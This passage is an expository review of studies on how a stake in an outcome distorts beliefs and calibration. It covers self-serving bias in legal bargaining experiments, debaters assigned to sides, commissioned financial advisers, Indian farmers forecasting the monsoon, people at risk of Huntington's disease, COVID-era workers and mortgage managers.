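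Both groups in the 1995 experiment ended up with the same side to argue, the same testimony and the same bonus, so the bias seems to arise mainly while people are reading. According to Autor, the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Prior and colleagues would call this motivated processing, which payment for correct answers usually comes too late to affect. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein similarly conclude from the whole series of experiments that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

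In their study of 468 American law students, Stark and Milyavsky write that earlier research had found that both lawyers and law students tend to become overconfident, and to judge fairness in their own favour, when they represent a client.

However, the Texas case can't show which stake is responsible. Someone playing the motorcyclist had an advocacy stake, because they wanted the driver to think the judge had made a large award. They also had an outcome stake, because they would receive the award if the negotiation failed and so did better if it really was large. That could have caused wishful thinking even if they had never had to argue with anyone.

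### Asking people to list the weaknesses in their case

In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by telling people about it, but this changed neither people's predictions nor how often they settled. The people they told expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think that they wouldn't be biased themselves.

In the 1997 experiment, the researchers asked the people in about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case after reading the testimony. They explained in a note that disputants often fail to think about these weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge's decision.

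| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between the two predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

People who made lists still disagreed about the award, but the person playing the motorcyclist was now about as likely to give the lower figure as the higher one. Making the lists removed the bias towards their own side, but did not make all their estimates accurate.

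People playing the motorcyclist also read in the note that awards are often lower than people in their position expect, while those playing the driver read that awards are often higher. Some may simply have moved their predictions in the suggested direction. The earlier failure of warnings makes this less likely, but no group in this experiment got the warning without the list. With 49 pairs, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

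Babcock and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which the psychologists Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions. Those people had no side to defend, so listing objections may correct a general habit of overlooking contrary evidence, and having a side may only strengthen that habit.

### Debaters who don't choose their side

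University debating tournaments separate advocacy from having a stake in the outcome better than the Texas case does. Debaters want to convince the judges, but most gain nothing if the facts support their side. They also know the organisers choose sides at random, so being told to defend a position gives them no reason to think it is right.

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021. The debaters argued about 19 motions in total. After learning the motion and their side, they had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't do any research. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another just after it, before hearing the result.

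One motion was "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement." Debaters on this motion had to give the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the United Kingdom. A figure above 35% helped the side proposing the motion. Other questions had answers that helped the opposition.

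The researchers rewarded these probabilities using a version of the Brier score. The chance of winning a prize was 1 minus the squared error, so a debater who said 70% had a 91% chance of winning if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Because the score changed the chance of winning rather than the size of the prize, it should in theory reward honesty even from people who dislike risk.

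Before the tournament, debaters who would later propose a motion had the same average beliefs about the facts as those who would later oppose it. After 15 minutes of preparation, the proposers gave probabilities 7 percentage points more favourable to the proposition than the opposers did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the proposition would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. That question excluded their own debate, so it measured how strong they thought the case was rather than how well they expected to speak. Before the debate, their side had no clear effect on how they divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion.

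The effects on facts and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations, about 21% of the average effect in the laboratory experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. To explain the difference, they suggest that journals may have favoured laboratory studies with large effects, and that researchers may have chosen topics on which people could easily persuade themselves. Among the debaters, the effect on factual beliefs varied by topic. It was 0.45 standard deviations on the free-movement motion, 0.83 on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and close to zero on several others.

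The seven-point effect was larger than the effect of the debaters' politics. When a motion suited their own left-wing or right-wing views, their factual beliefs favoured it by only 4.6 points more. The comparison would probably be different for the general public, because most of the debaters were fairly liberal and some motions didn't divide left from right.

### What an hour of argument and a larger prize changed

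A debate could bring the two sides' beliefs closer together, since it exposes both to the same arguments. The table shows the gaps between the sides in percentage points. The confidence figures come from the two online tournaments, the only ones that measured confidence both times.

| Gap | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs, by side argued | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the proposition, by side argued | 6.9 | 7.9 |
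| Factual beliefs, by political leaning | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Either change in the gaps between the two sides could have been due to chance. Debaters had listened to their opponents, since the average number of opposing arguments they said they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The political gap also shrank, perhaps because many debaters had spent an hour arguing against their own politics. But hearing the other side did little to reduce the bias that came from having a side to argue. The next day, after at least one debate on an unrelated subject, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it was right after the original debate.

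At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly set the prize for each belief question at either €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was about the same with either prize, at 7.5 points for €5 and 8.1 for €50. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points with the larger prize, but this could have been due to chance. Debaters could not look up the answers, so the result fits experiments on wishful thinking, in which larger bonuses mainly helped people who could get better evidence.

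The prizes also give a rough measure of calibration. The tournaments' adjudicators, who had no side, answered the same questions and had an average 69% chance of winning. Debaters had about a 66% chance with the small prize and 65% with the large one. Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have had a 75% chance, and no perfectly calibrated person can expect to do worse than that. Both groups were therefore miscalibrated, and most of the miscalibration did not come from being on a side. A few misleading questions could account for some of it, because there were only about 30 facts. The adjudicators may also have differed from the debaters in other ways, so the gap of three or four points is only a rough estimate of the harm from having to argue.

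More experienced debaters showed less bias about facts, with a gap of 4 points among those with more than the median experience and 10 points among those with less. But they were just as biased as less experienced debaters in their confidence in their side's case. Debaters who had often reached the late rounds of big tournaments showed the same pattern. Experience may have taught debaters to keep facts separate from arguments, but people who were less biased to begin with may also have been more likely to stay in debating.

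The adjudicators, most of whom were experienced debaters, expected the bias. When the researchers asked them to predict the gap in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, they said 10.5 points, and the actual gap was 7.8. Debaters evidently know that people persuade themselves that their assigned side is right, but as with the warnings in the Texas case, knowing this wasn't enough to prevent the bias.

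### Advisers who earn a commission

Financial advisers often earn more if a client buys a particular product. *Persistent bias in advice-giving* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) tested whether a single such payment changes what advisers do afterwards. The advisers saw the odds and payoffs of three gambles and recommended one to a client who didn't know them. One gamble was so risky that only someone who enjoyed risk should have wanted it. Some advisers got a small bonus for recommending it.

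More than half of the advisers offered the bonus recommended the risky gamble, but almost none of the others did. All the advisers then chose a gamble for themselves, with no bonus. Slightly less than 10% of those never offered a bonus chose the risky one, compared with almost three times that share of those who had been offered one. When they advised another client, again without a bonus, 30% of those who had been offered the bonus earlier recommended the risky gamble, while almost none of the others did.

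Chen and Gesche think the advisers were protecting their self-image. An adviser who recommended the risky gamble for money and then avoided it would have to admit that the money had swayed them, whereas one who decided it was a good gamble could keep a clear conscience. The advisers' behavior is weaker evidence about calibration than the debating results, because they already knew the odds and nobody asked them to estimate anything. They may have changed how much risk they were willing to take, or just wanted to be consistent.

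*Bribing the Self*, a 2020 paper by Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues, comes closer to measuring a belief. About 900 online workers advised clients on two investments, one of which paid the adviser a commission. Some learned about the commission before reviewing the investments and others afterwards. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the share of advisers who thought the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. Advisers earned nothing for accuracy on this question, so some may have been making excuses for their advice rather than reporting what they believed.

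Timing matters here much as in the Texas case, because advisers who have already formed an opinion of a product find it harder to convince themselves that it suits the client. Saccardo told Carnegie Mellon University that delaying news of the commission, and leaving less room for ambiguity in advisers' judgments, could reduce their self-deception. Such a delay is harder to arrange outside an experiment, because an adviser who has sold a fund for years already knows what it pays. In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (2016), Chen and Gesche similarly warn that bans on commissions may take a long time to work, because advisers who sold a product under the old rules may go on recommending it to avoid casting doubt on their past advice.

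### Why arguing changes what people believe

Protecting one's self-image could explain the results of a 1959 experiment in which the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those who got $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than people who got nothing, but those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual interpretation is that $20 was enough to excuse the lie, so people had less need to believe it. If so, people can persuade themselves less when they have more to gain from arguing for something, at least if they feel guilty about what they are saying. The experiment was small, with 20 people in each of the three groups. Guilt is also unlikely to explain the debaters' results, because they had a good excuse for anything they argued.

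Von Hippel and Trivers propose that people deceive themselves because sincere advocates are more convincing. In a 2019 laboratory experiment with 688 people, Schwardmann and van der Weele told some participants that they would have to persuade others that they had done well on an intelligence test. Knowing this alone raised participants' stated probability that they had done well by about 6 percentage points.

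Because the organisers of the debating tournaments assigned sides at random, researchers could test whether debaters do better when they argue for what they already believe about the facts. Debaters whose side matched their beliefs scored slightly better with the adjudicators, though the evidence for this was weak. Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that people change their beliefs in order to gain it, because debaters may find it easier to speak well for a position they already understand.

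A simpler explanation does not require self-deception. Someone who must defend a position looks for arguments in its favour, finds more of them than arguments against it, and forgets that they went looking for them. A restaurant owner who spends a week writing a speech against a higher minimum wage will end up knowing many reasons to oppose it. Knowing so many may feel like evidence against the increase, even though the owner has learned little about how many good reasons there are to support it.

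After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, 44% of the effect on confidence and 58% of the effect on charitable giving. These estimates are rough because debaters who had already persuaded themselves may have found it easier to think of supporting arguments, and because counting arguments ignores how persuasive each one seemed. Still, it makes sense that arguments would affect confidence in a case more than beliefs about a statistic, since most of the arguments don't mention the statistic.

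One-sided search also explains why listing weaknesses helped in the Texas case. Making the list led people to look for points they had neglected, even though they still had every reason to bargain hard. It is less clear why hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't help the debaters. They may have treated their opponents' points as something to rebut, whereas people who list their own weaknesses have to find points they consider sound. After the debate, 54.5% of the arguments the debaters could think of favoured their own side, down only slightly from 57%.

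Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Some participants earn money for writing messages that persuade others to support or oppose a position on a social issue. Others earn money just for summarising the arguments on one side, without having to convince anyone. If self-deception helps people persuade, those writing persuasive messages should change their own beliefs more than those writing summaries. If both groups change equally, exposure to one-sided material would be enough to explain the effect. A researcher who spent months compiling the case for an employer could then be at risk of the same bias without trying to persuade anyone.

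## Field studies of people whose money or health depends on the answer

Field studies can test whether larger and longer-lasting stakes make people more accurate. In the laboratory, people usually have a few minutes to think and a few dollars at stake, while a farmer who misjudges the weather can lose a year's crop but has also had decades to learn to judge it better. But researchers can't assign poverty, an inherited disease or a career in mortgage finance at random, so people with different stakes usually differ in other ways too.

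### Ten stones and the monsoon

Farmers in the dry parts of southern India must decide each year whether the monsoon has really begun. Seeds sown after an early shower may not germinate if no more rain follows, but a crop sown too late misses rain it could have used. Giné, Townsend and Vickery (*Forecasting when it matters*, 2009) studied 1,054 farming households in 37 villages in Andhra Pradesh. In the previous ten years, almost three-quarters had abandoned a crop at least once, and 22% had replanted one.

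Interviewers gave each farmer ten stones and a sheet of paper with a box for each *kartis*, a period of about two weeks in the traditional solar calendar. The farmers placed the stones to show when they thought the monsoon would start, with each stone standing for a 10% chance. Most used three or four boxes, and nobody put all ten stones in one. Farmers also said how deep the soil had to be wet before they would sow. The researchers converted that depth into millimetres of rain and used records from a gauge less than ten miles away to find when that much had fallen in each year on record.

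To score a farmer, Giné and colleagues compared the stones with the records using a standard statistic:

χ² = Σ (√(*S*/*H*) · *H*ₖ − √(*H*/*S*) · *S*ₖ)² / (*H*ₖ + *S*ₖ)

Here *S*ₖ is the number of stones in period *k*, and *H*ₖ is the number of years in which the monsoon started in that period. *S* is the total number of stones (ten), and *H* the total number of years. The square roots adjust for the difference between those totals. A score of zero means the stones match the records exactly, and higher scores mean a worse match. The table shows two invented farmers who live near a gauge with 20 years of records.

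| Period | Years in which the monsoon started | First farmer's stones | Second farmer's stones | Added to second farmer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Early June | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Late June | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Early July | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

The first farmer scores zero. The second, who expects the rains too late, scores 7.1, which is about average for the survey.

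This measure is closer to calibration than most in research on stakes because it compares probabilities with frequencies. But it can't show resolution, since the interviewers asked about the monsoon in general, not the coming one. A farmer could get a perfect score by knowing the base rates, without having any idea whether this year's rains will be early.

For about two-thirds of the farmers, the gap between the beliefs they expressed with the stones and the rainfall records was small enough to be due to chance. This test would miss many real errors, because ten stones and a few decades of rainfall are not much data. It is more telling that the farmers didn't lean towards expecting early rains, even though late rains would lose them money. Earlier research in the region found that a delay of one standard deviation reduced farm profits by 15% for the median household and 35% for the poorest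 quarter. The average farmer expected the rains about three days too early in one of the two districts and about three days too late in the other.

Farmers also seem to have believed the forecasts they gave with the stones. Those who expected the monsoon one period later planted five or six days later, even after the researchers allowed for when the rains came. Among farmers who had attended a meeting about rainfall insurance, those who expected a late monsoon were more likely to buy it.

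### Which farmers were accurate, and what it earned them

Farmers with fewer ways of coping with a bad year knew more about the rains. Households that couldn't get credit had scores about 13% lower (lower is better) than similar households that could. Owners of more valuable houses and land had worse scores, as did members of chit funds, which are savings groups that can help a family through a bad season. Households that cultivated more land, and so had more at stake in the weather, did better. These results fit the costly-information models, which predict that people with the most to lose from a mistake will learn the most. Literacy and schooling made no clear difference.

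Some of the evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The result for credit was clear when the researchers used each farmer's own definition of how much rain starts the monsoon, but not when they used the district average. Farmers with more land under rice, which they usually irrigate, seemed less accurate, as the theory predicts, but this could have been due to chance. Farmers who faced more erratic rain scored better under the district average and, less clearly, worse under their own definitions. Together, all the measured differences between households and villages explained less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

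Giné and colleagues then tested whether more accurate farmers earned more. Knowing when the monsoon starts should matter a lot for rain-fed crops such as groundnuts and very little for irrigated rice. They found that less accurate farmers did worse with their rain-fed crops, compared with their rice. By their calculation, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy would earn an average farmer another 1,500 to 1,800 rupees a year, which is 8 to 9% of the value of farm production, or 5 to 6% of household income. Comparing crops on the same farm helps to rule out that accurate forecasters are just better farmers in general. However, the comparison relies on households that grew both kinds of crop, and rice covered less than a tenth of the land.

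This evidence doesn't prove that need made farmers accurate. Poorer farmers may spend more time in their own fields, or may have had more practice with rain-fed crops. But reverse causation is less of a worry than usual. If accuracy raises income, accurate farmers should end up richer. They were poorer, which suggests that the effect of need outweighs any such gain.

Farmers still had much to learn about when the monsoon would arrive, even though their livelihoods depended on it. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, used the same survey method in 250 villages in the state of Telangana. On average, farmers expected the monsoon close to the date it arrived, but some expected it as much as four weeks earlier than others. Nearly half of this variation was between farmers in the same village, who get much the same rain.

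Burlig and colleagues offered randomly chosen villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start, issued about 40 days ahead. The forecast had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years. It moved farmers' beliefs 26% closer to the actual date than beliefs in villages without it, and food consumption per person rose by 7%. Farmers' stake in knowing the date had evidently not been enough to get them this information, because no good forecast for their region had been widely available.

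The trial also offers weak evidence on how farmers respond to unwelcome news. The forecast was for an average monsoon, which was good news for farmers who had expected a late one and bad news for those who had expected an early one. Farmers who got good news clearly invested more in their farms. Those who got bad news seemed to cut back by only about a quarter of that amount, and even that cut could have been due to chance. Wishful thinking could explain the difference, but so could anything that makes it easier to expand a farm than to shrink it.

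Inflation allows a similar comparison on a much larger scale, because families lose more by ignoring rising prices when prices are rising fast. In survey experiments published in 2017, Alberto Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that people in the United States, where inflation was low, had weaker prior beliefs about it than people in Argentina, where it was high. Michael Weber and colleagues reported in 2025 that households and firms in rich countries became better informed as inflation rose, and so changed their expectations less when researchers gave them information about it. These findings fit the idea that people try harder to learn about inflation when they have more to lose by ignoring it. But high inflation is also in the news and visible in shops, so people may learn about it without trying.

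### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills about 20 years later. The child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene mutation that causes it, and everyone with the mutation eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, people have been able to find out for certain whether they have the mutation by taking a blood test. The laboratory fee is $200 to $300, which is little compared with the value of knowing when to retire or how much to save.

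In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey used data on 1,001 people at risk for Huntington disease who had not taken the genetic test when they joined a study in the United States and Canada. About every nine months, participants estimated their chance of having the mutation, from 0 to 100. An examiner who didn't know their genetic status checked them for physical signs of the disease and recorded a level of confidence that they had it, but didn't tell them the result.

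Only about 7% of participants took the test during the ten years of the study, but those who declined it could still be well calibrated. A young person with no symptoms who estimates their risk at 50% and never finds out is perfectly calibrated, and gives up only the chance of better resolution.

The participants' stated probabilities are the stronger evidence of bias. People with few or no signs put their risk at about 40% on average. That may have been reasonable, because the risk falls below 50% as people grow older without symptoms, and about half of the participants were over 45. But as the signs became more obvious and the real risk approached 100%, stated risk rose by only about one point for each ten-point increase in real risk. Examiners were at least 99% confident that some participants had the disease. Those participants put their risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there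 was no chance they had the mutation.

Those who were uncertain whether they had the mutation also acted on the optimism they expressed to interviewers. People who knew they had it were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those who knew they didn't, and much more likely to make major changes to their finances. Uncertain people behaved almost the same as those who knew they were free of the mutation, although their real risk should have put them somewhere in between. This was largely true even of those whose symptoms implied a risk above 90%, though they may have been slightly more likely to retire.

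Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model in which people can choose to take a test. Suppose that being healthy, with suitable plans, is worth 1 to a person, and being ill, with suitable plans, is worth 0. Someone who plans for good health and then falls ill loses a further Ω. People also get pleasure from looking forward to the future, and δ is the importance of that pleasure compared with the future itself. At low and moderate levels of risk, people who haven't taken the test believe they are healthy and plan accordingly. If the probability of having the mutation is *p*, a test would save them an average of *p*Ω in bad planning and cost them an average of *p*δ in lost hope. Before subtracting its price, the test is therefore worth

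*p*(Ω − δ).

If Ω is 0.5 and δ is 0.3, the test is worth 0.10 to someone with a 50% risk and 0.14 to someone with a 70% risk. People should therefore be more willing to take the test as their risk rises, and in the study those with the clearest signs were the most likely to take it. If δ is 0.6, however, the test's value is negative at any risk, so people are better off refusing it even if it's free. In this model, people want other things besides accuracy, so someone who stays wrongly hopeful isn't making a mistake.

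### When unawareness is a symptom

The disease itself may cause some of this optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* that damage to certain parts of the brain can leave people unable to recognise their own impairments, a condition called anosognosia. For example, some people who are paralysed on one side of the body insist that nothing is wrong. Huntington's disease damages the brain regions that doctors associate with anosognosia.

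Patients with Huntington's disease overrate their own abilities but can judge other people's accurately, so they haven't simply lost the ability to recognise the symptoms. Klinowski and Paulsen also cite research that followed people who had tested positive for the mutation. Half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first. A wish to avoid the truth about their genes can't easily explain this, because they already knew they had the mutation.

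This explanation fits better than the economic one with the finding that people with the most visible symptoms of Huntington's were the most likely to say they had no risk of the disease. In Oster and colleagues' model, the share who say this should never rise with the real risk, because people eventually give up a belief in perfect health as the evidence against it mounts.

Oster and colleagues considered whether mental decline could explain their results. They argued that people with mild signs also failed to adjust their estimates, and that confusion wouldn't make people consistently too optimistic. But anosognosia would, and Klinowski and Paulsen cite evidence that it can begin before a diagnosis. Some participants may also have had signs that only a trained examiner would notice. Oster and colleagues tried to account for this when calculating the real risks, but such corrections are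 approximate. The study is still good evidence that people avoid frightening information, but it is weaker evidence about how much fear distorts a healthy person's beliefs. The most extreme cases of denial are the hardest to interpret.

### Workers called back during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers study fear of illness in people with healthy brains. In *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024) surveyed Americans who were working from home or furloughed and would have to return to their workplaces on a date someone else had set. They ran the survey in four waves between 6 and 25 May 2020. After excluding a few people, mostly because they had already tested positive for the virus, they had 3,877 respondents.

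According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (2022), people due back at the office soon were more optimistic about the extra risk of infection at work than people due back later, and more pessimistic about the risk of staying at home. Both differences make going back seem less dangerous by comparison. The shift was larger among people who were over 60 or had medical conditions that made the virus more dangerous. It did not vary with gender, education, income or political views.

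The main weakness of this design is that it compares different people instead of following the same people as their return to work approached. Employers may have called staff back sooner where infections were rarer or the workplace was safer, in which case those workers were right to worry less. Workers about to return may also have just heard about new precautions. Neither explanation accounts as easily for the greater pessimism about staying at home, or for the larger shift among people in poor health.

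People in the survey became more optimistic, and the shift was larger when they had more to fear. The survey doesn't show that this optimism made anyone's calibration worse, because researchers had no reliable figures in May 2020 for the risk in a particular office. People who overestimated the risk at first could have become more accurate as they became more hopeful.

These results also count against the idea that high stakes restrain wishful thinking, though less than they first seem to. A 65-year-old with heart disease has more to lose by underestimating the virus than a healthy 30-year-old does, so we might expect the older worker to judge it more carefully. But these workers had to go back whatever they believed, so accuracy could help them decide whether to wear a mask or avoid the canteen, but not whether to take the main risk. Their stake in the outcome was therefore much larger than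 their stake in being accurate, and in that situation Brunnermeier and Parker's model also predicts a lot of optimism.

Selective memory may make it easier for people to play down a risk, because they don't have to explain a change of mind if they forget that they were once worried. In a field experiment described in *Motivated Risk Assessments* (Islam, 2021), people with a motive to play down a risk also tended to underestimate how risky they had previously said it was.

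### Mortgage managers who bought houses

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people suspected that bankers had kept selling mortgage investments despite knowing that American house prices would collapse. If so, the bankers had an advocacy stake and lied. But they might have believed in what they were selling. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) investigated this by examining the bankers' own home purchases and sales. A house is a large part of most families' wealth, so someone who expected a crash had a strong reason to sell, or at least not to buy more property.

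The researchers used the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of bundling loans such as mortgages into investments, to pick 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgages. They traced the managers' property deals from 2000 to 2010 in public records, and did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts are a good comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned more in the boom. Across 20 large cities, average house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%.

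The managers were no more likely than the others to sell before the crash, and many of them bought homes. The table shows how many second homes and more expensive replacement homes each group bought in 2005, and how much each group gained or lost from 2000 to 2010 by trading instead of keeping the homes it started with.

| Group | Purchases in 2005 per 100 homeowners | Effect of trading on total return (percentage points) |
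|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 12.1 | −3.8 |
| Stock analysts | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Lawyers | 8.2 | −2.0 |

After adjusting for age and for whether people already had more than one home, Cheng and colleagues found clear differences between the managers and the analysts on both measures. The differences between the managers and the lawyers could have been due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that the managers did no better than outsiders, not that they did worse. The losses look small because the calculation assumes that everyone also held a lot of cash.

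Cheng and colleagues tested several reasons why managers who foresaw the crash might still have bought homes. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the other groups did, which is evidence against their having borrowed more so that lenders would bear the losses. Once the crash came, they were quicker than the other groups to sell homes bought in 2004–06, which is evidence against their having spent their bonuses on homes to enjoy for years. Many of those who sold had lost their jobs, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

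People with an advocacy stake did especially badly. Among the managers, 161 worked for firms that sold mortgage investments and 239 for firms that bought them. Trading cost the sellers 7.2 percentage points and the buyers 1.6. If the sellers had been deceiving their customers about housing, their own property deals should have gone better. The result fits the experiments on self-persuasion, although people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take jobs at the selling firms.

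The study is better evidence that the managers were sincere than that they were poorly calibrated. All 400 managers faced the same crash, so the study is closer to one test of their judgment than to 400. A manager who gave a crash a 20% chance in 2005 and bought a house anyway could have been perfectly calibrated. Cheng and colleagues accept that even a rational person with all of the managers' information might not have spotted the bubble. They also couldn't see the managers' other investments, some of which might have been bets against housing. The managers' home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime mortgages, which were loans to riskier borrowers in a different part of the market. Overall, the managers were well informed and had their own money at risk, but they judged the market no better than lawyers did.

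### Advisers who follow their own advice

Financial advisers' own investments provide a similar test that doesn't depend on a single event. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), the economists Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero compared the personal investments of a large sample of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers traded often, chased funds that had recently done well, and preferred expensive funds run by professional managers to cheap ones that track the market. They bought the same kinds of funds for themselves as they recommended to clients, although critics often say that advisers recommend expensive funds to earn commission.

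The advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to reassure by owning the same investments. So most of them probably believed in their own advice, and following it cost them money.

As with the mortgage managers, this rules out the simplest explanation of conflicts of interest but doesn't show that such conflicts are harmless. Years of recommending expensive funds may have persuaded advisers that the funds were good, much as a single commission continued to affect advisers' choices in Chen and Gesche's experiment. People who already believed in such funds may also have been more likely to want the job. In either case, requiring advisers to invest their own money alongside their clients, as the "skin in the game" argument recommends, would change little, because many already do.

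### How denial spreads among colleagues

The mortgage managers worked alongside people with the same interests. Cheng and colleagues mention the economist Roland Bénabou's 2013 model of collective denial. In this model, as in other models of wishful thinking, people can ignore bad news, which spares them some dread but leads to worse decisions. Bénabou's contribution was to show that whether a person prefers to face the facts can depend on whether their colleagues do.

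In a simplified example with invented figures, a bank's mortgage investments are in trouble. A trader who faces this can save $50,000 by preparing, perhaps by not buying a bigger house. But the trader then has to live with dread, and would give up a quarter of the expected loss to avoid that dread.

| What colleagues do | Trader's expected loss | Price of dread | Savings from preparing | Trader's better choice |
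|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the facts and sell | $100,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | Face the facts |
| Deny them and keep buying | $400,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Deny them |

Colleagues in denial make the coming losses worse, which makes the truth more painful and denial more tempting. Everyone in the bank is in the same position as the trader, so banks tend to stay as realistic or as deluded as they already are, even when they have the same information. When colleagues' optimism does some good, for example by making them work harder on a project that might still succeed, the truth becomes less painful and denial is less likely to spread.

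The housing data contain a hint of this pattern. Trading cost managers 7.7 percentage points at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis, but only 1.3 points at those whose shares did best. Shared delusion inside the worst firms would explain the difference, but so would hiring, if those firms attracted optimists, or redundancies that forced people to sell their homes at a bad time. Bénabou's model is a plausible explanation of the crisis, but these data can't confirm it because nobody has measured what the managers' colleagues believed.

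### Feedback, control and fear

The people in these studies all had a lot at stake, so the size of the stake can't explain why only some were accurate. They also differed in how often they learned the answer, what they could do about it, and how frightening it was.

| People | How they learn the answer | What they can do about it | How frightening it is | What they believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
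| Indian farmers | Every year, whether they want to or not | Choose when to sow | Moderately | Close to the records on average |
| People at risk of Huntington's disease | From a test they can refuse, or by falling ill | Plan their lives, but not prevent the disease | Extremely | Far too optimistic when symptoms were clear |
| Workers called back during COVID-19 | Rarely, and only in part | Take precautions, but not stay at home | Very | More optimistic as their return approached |
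| Mortgage managers | From one nationwide crash | Sell, or not buy | Not very, during a boom | No more cautious than outsiders |
| Financial advisers | From returns that depend heavily on luck | Choose other funds | Not very | Sincere faith in expensive funds |

Control over the consequences doesn't seem to be enough to make people well calibrated. The mortgage managers could have avoided most of their losses by not buying, and the advisers could have quickly switched to cheaper funds. Farmers can't control the rain, only how they prepare for it.

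Differences in feedback fit the results better. A 50-year-old farmer has seen the monsoon arrive dozens of times, and each time could see whether sowing early or late would have been better. The managers had never seen house prices fall across the whole country. Advisers see their returns every year, but a bad year can always be bad luck, and they rarely see what they would have earned in a cheaper fund. To correct a belief, feedback has to show people that the belief was wrong, not just that things turned out badly.

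Lack of experience can also cause errors unrelated to wishful thinking. Giné and colleagues cite a 2007 study of people planning to emigrate for the first time, whose futures depended heavily on whether they would find work abroad and how much it would pay. They presumably hoped for the best, yet they underestimated both their chances of finding work and their likely pay, compared with what similar migrants experienced.

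People can avoid feedback they fear. Someone at risk of Huntington's disease can put off the test for decades, whereas a farmer can't avoid finding out when the monsoon started. People may therefore be less accurate about an important question that a cheap, reliable test could answer than about one on which evidence arrives every June whether they want it or not. The experiments by Engelmann and colleagues support a separate role for fear, since participants tended to judge painful outcomes less likely than warranted even when they had just seen the evidence.

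These comparisons can't show how much each factor matters, because the groups differ in all of them at once, as well as in age, country and occupation.

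## Surveys of self-interest and beliefs about economics and climate

Farmers waiting for the monsoon and managers who sold mortgage investments had unusually large stakes. Opinion surveys cover the general public, most of whom have smaller stakes in questions about taxes, wages or energy. But survey researchers usually ask people which policies they want, and less often what they think is true.

An unemployed engineer and an employed one could agree on every fact about unemployment benefits, including how much they discourage job-seeking, and still disagree about raising benefits because only one of them would get the money. Self-interest affects calibration only if it also changes what people believe about the facts, for example by leading the unemployed engineer to underestimate how much benefits discourage job-seeking.

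### Self-interest and policy opinions

For decades, most political scientists thought self-interest had little effect even on policy opinions. The political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the research around 1990 and concluded that people's material circumstances usually predict their opinions weakly. General political attitudes, such as ideology and party loyalty, predict them much better. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) found the same pattern in American election surveys from 1972 to 2004, which asked about national health insurance and whether the government should guarantee jobs and incomes.

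Sears and Funk found exceptions when people had large, clear stakes, especially in their taxes. A later national survey tested whether clarity matters by varying what people thought about before they gave their opinions on Social Security, the tax deduction for mortgage interest and health benefits for domestic partners. People were more likely to recognise their own interest and act on it when their stake was clear.

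Weeden and Kurzban (2014) challenged the consensus in their book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind*. They explain in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest* that they started by checking specific claims, such as that unemployed people don't especially favour policies that would help them. In a large American survey, about three-quarters of the unemployed thought the government should be responsible for giving unemployed people a decent standard of living, compared with less than half of full-time workers. Over half of the unemployed wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers.

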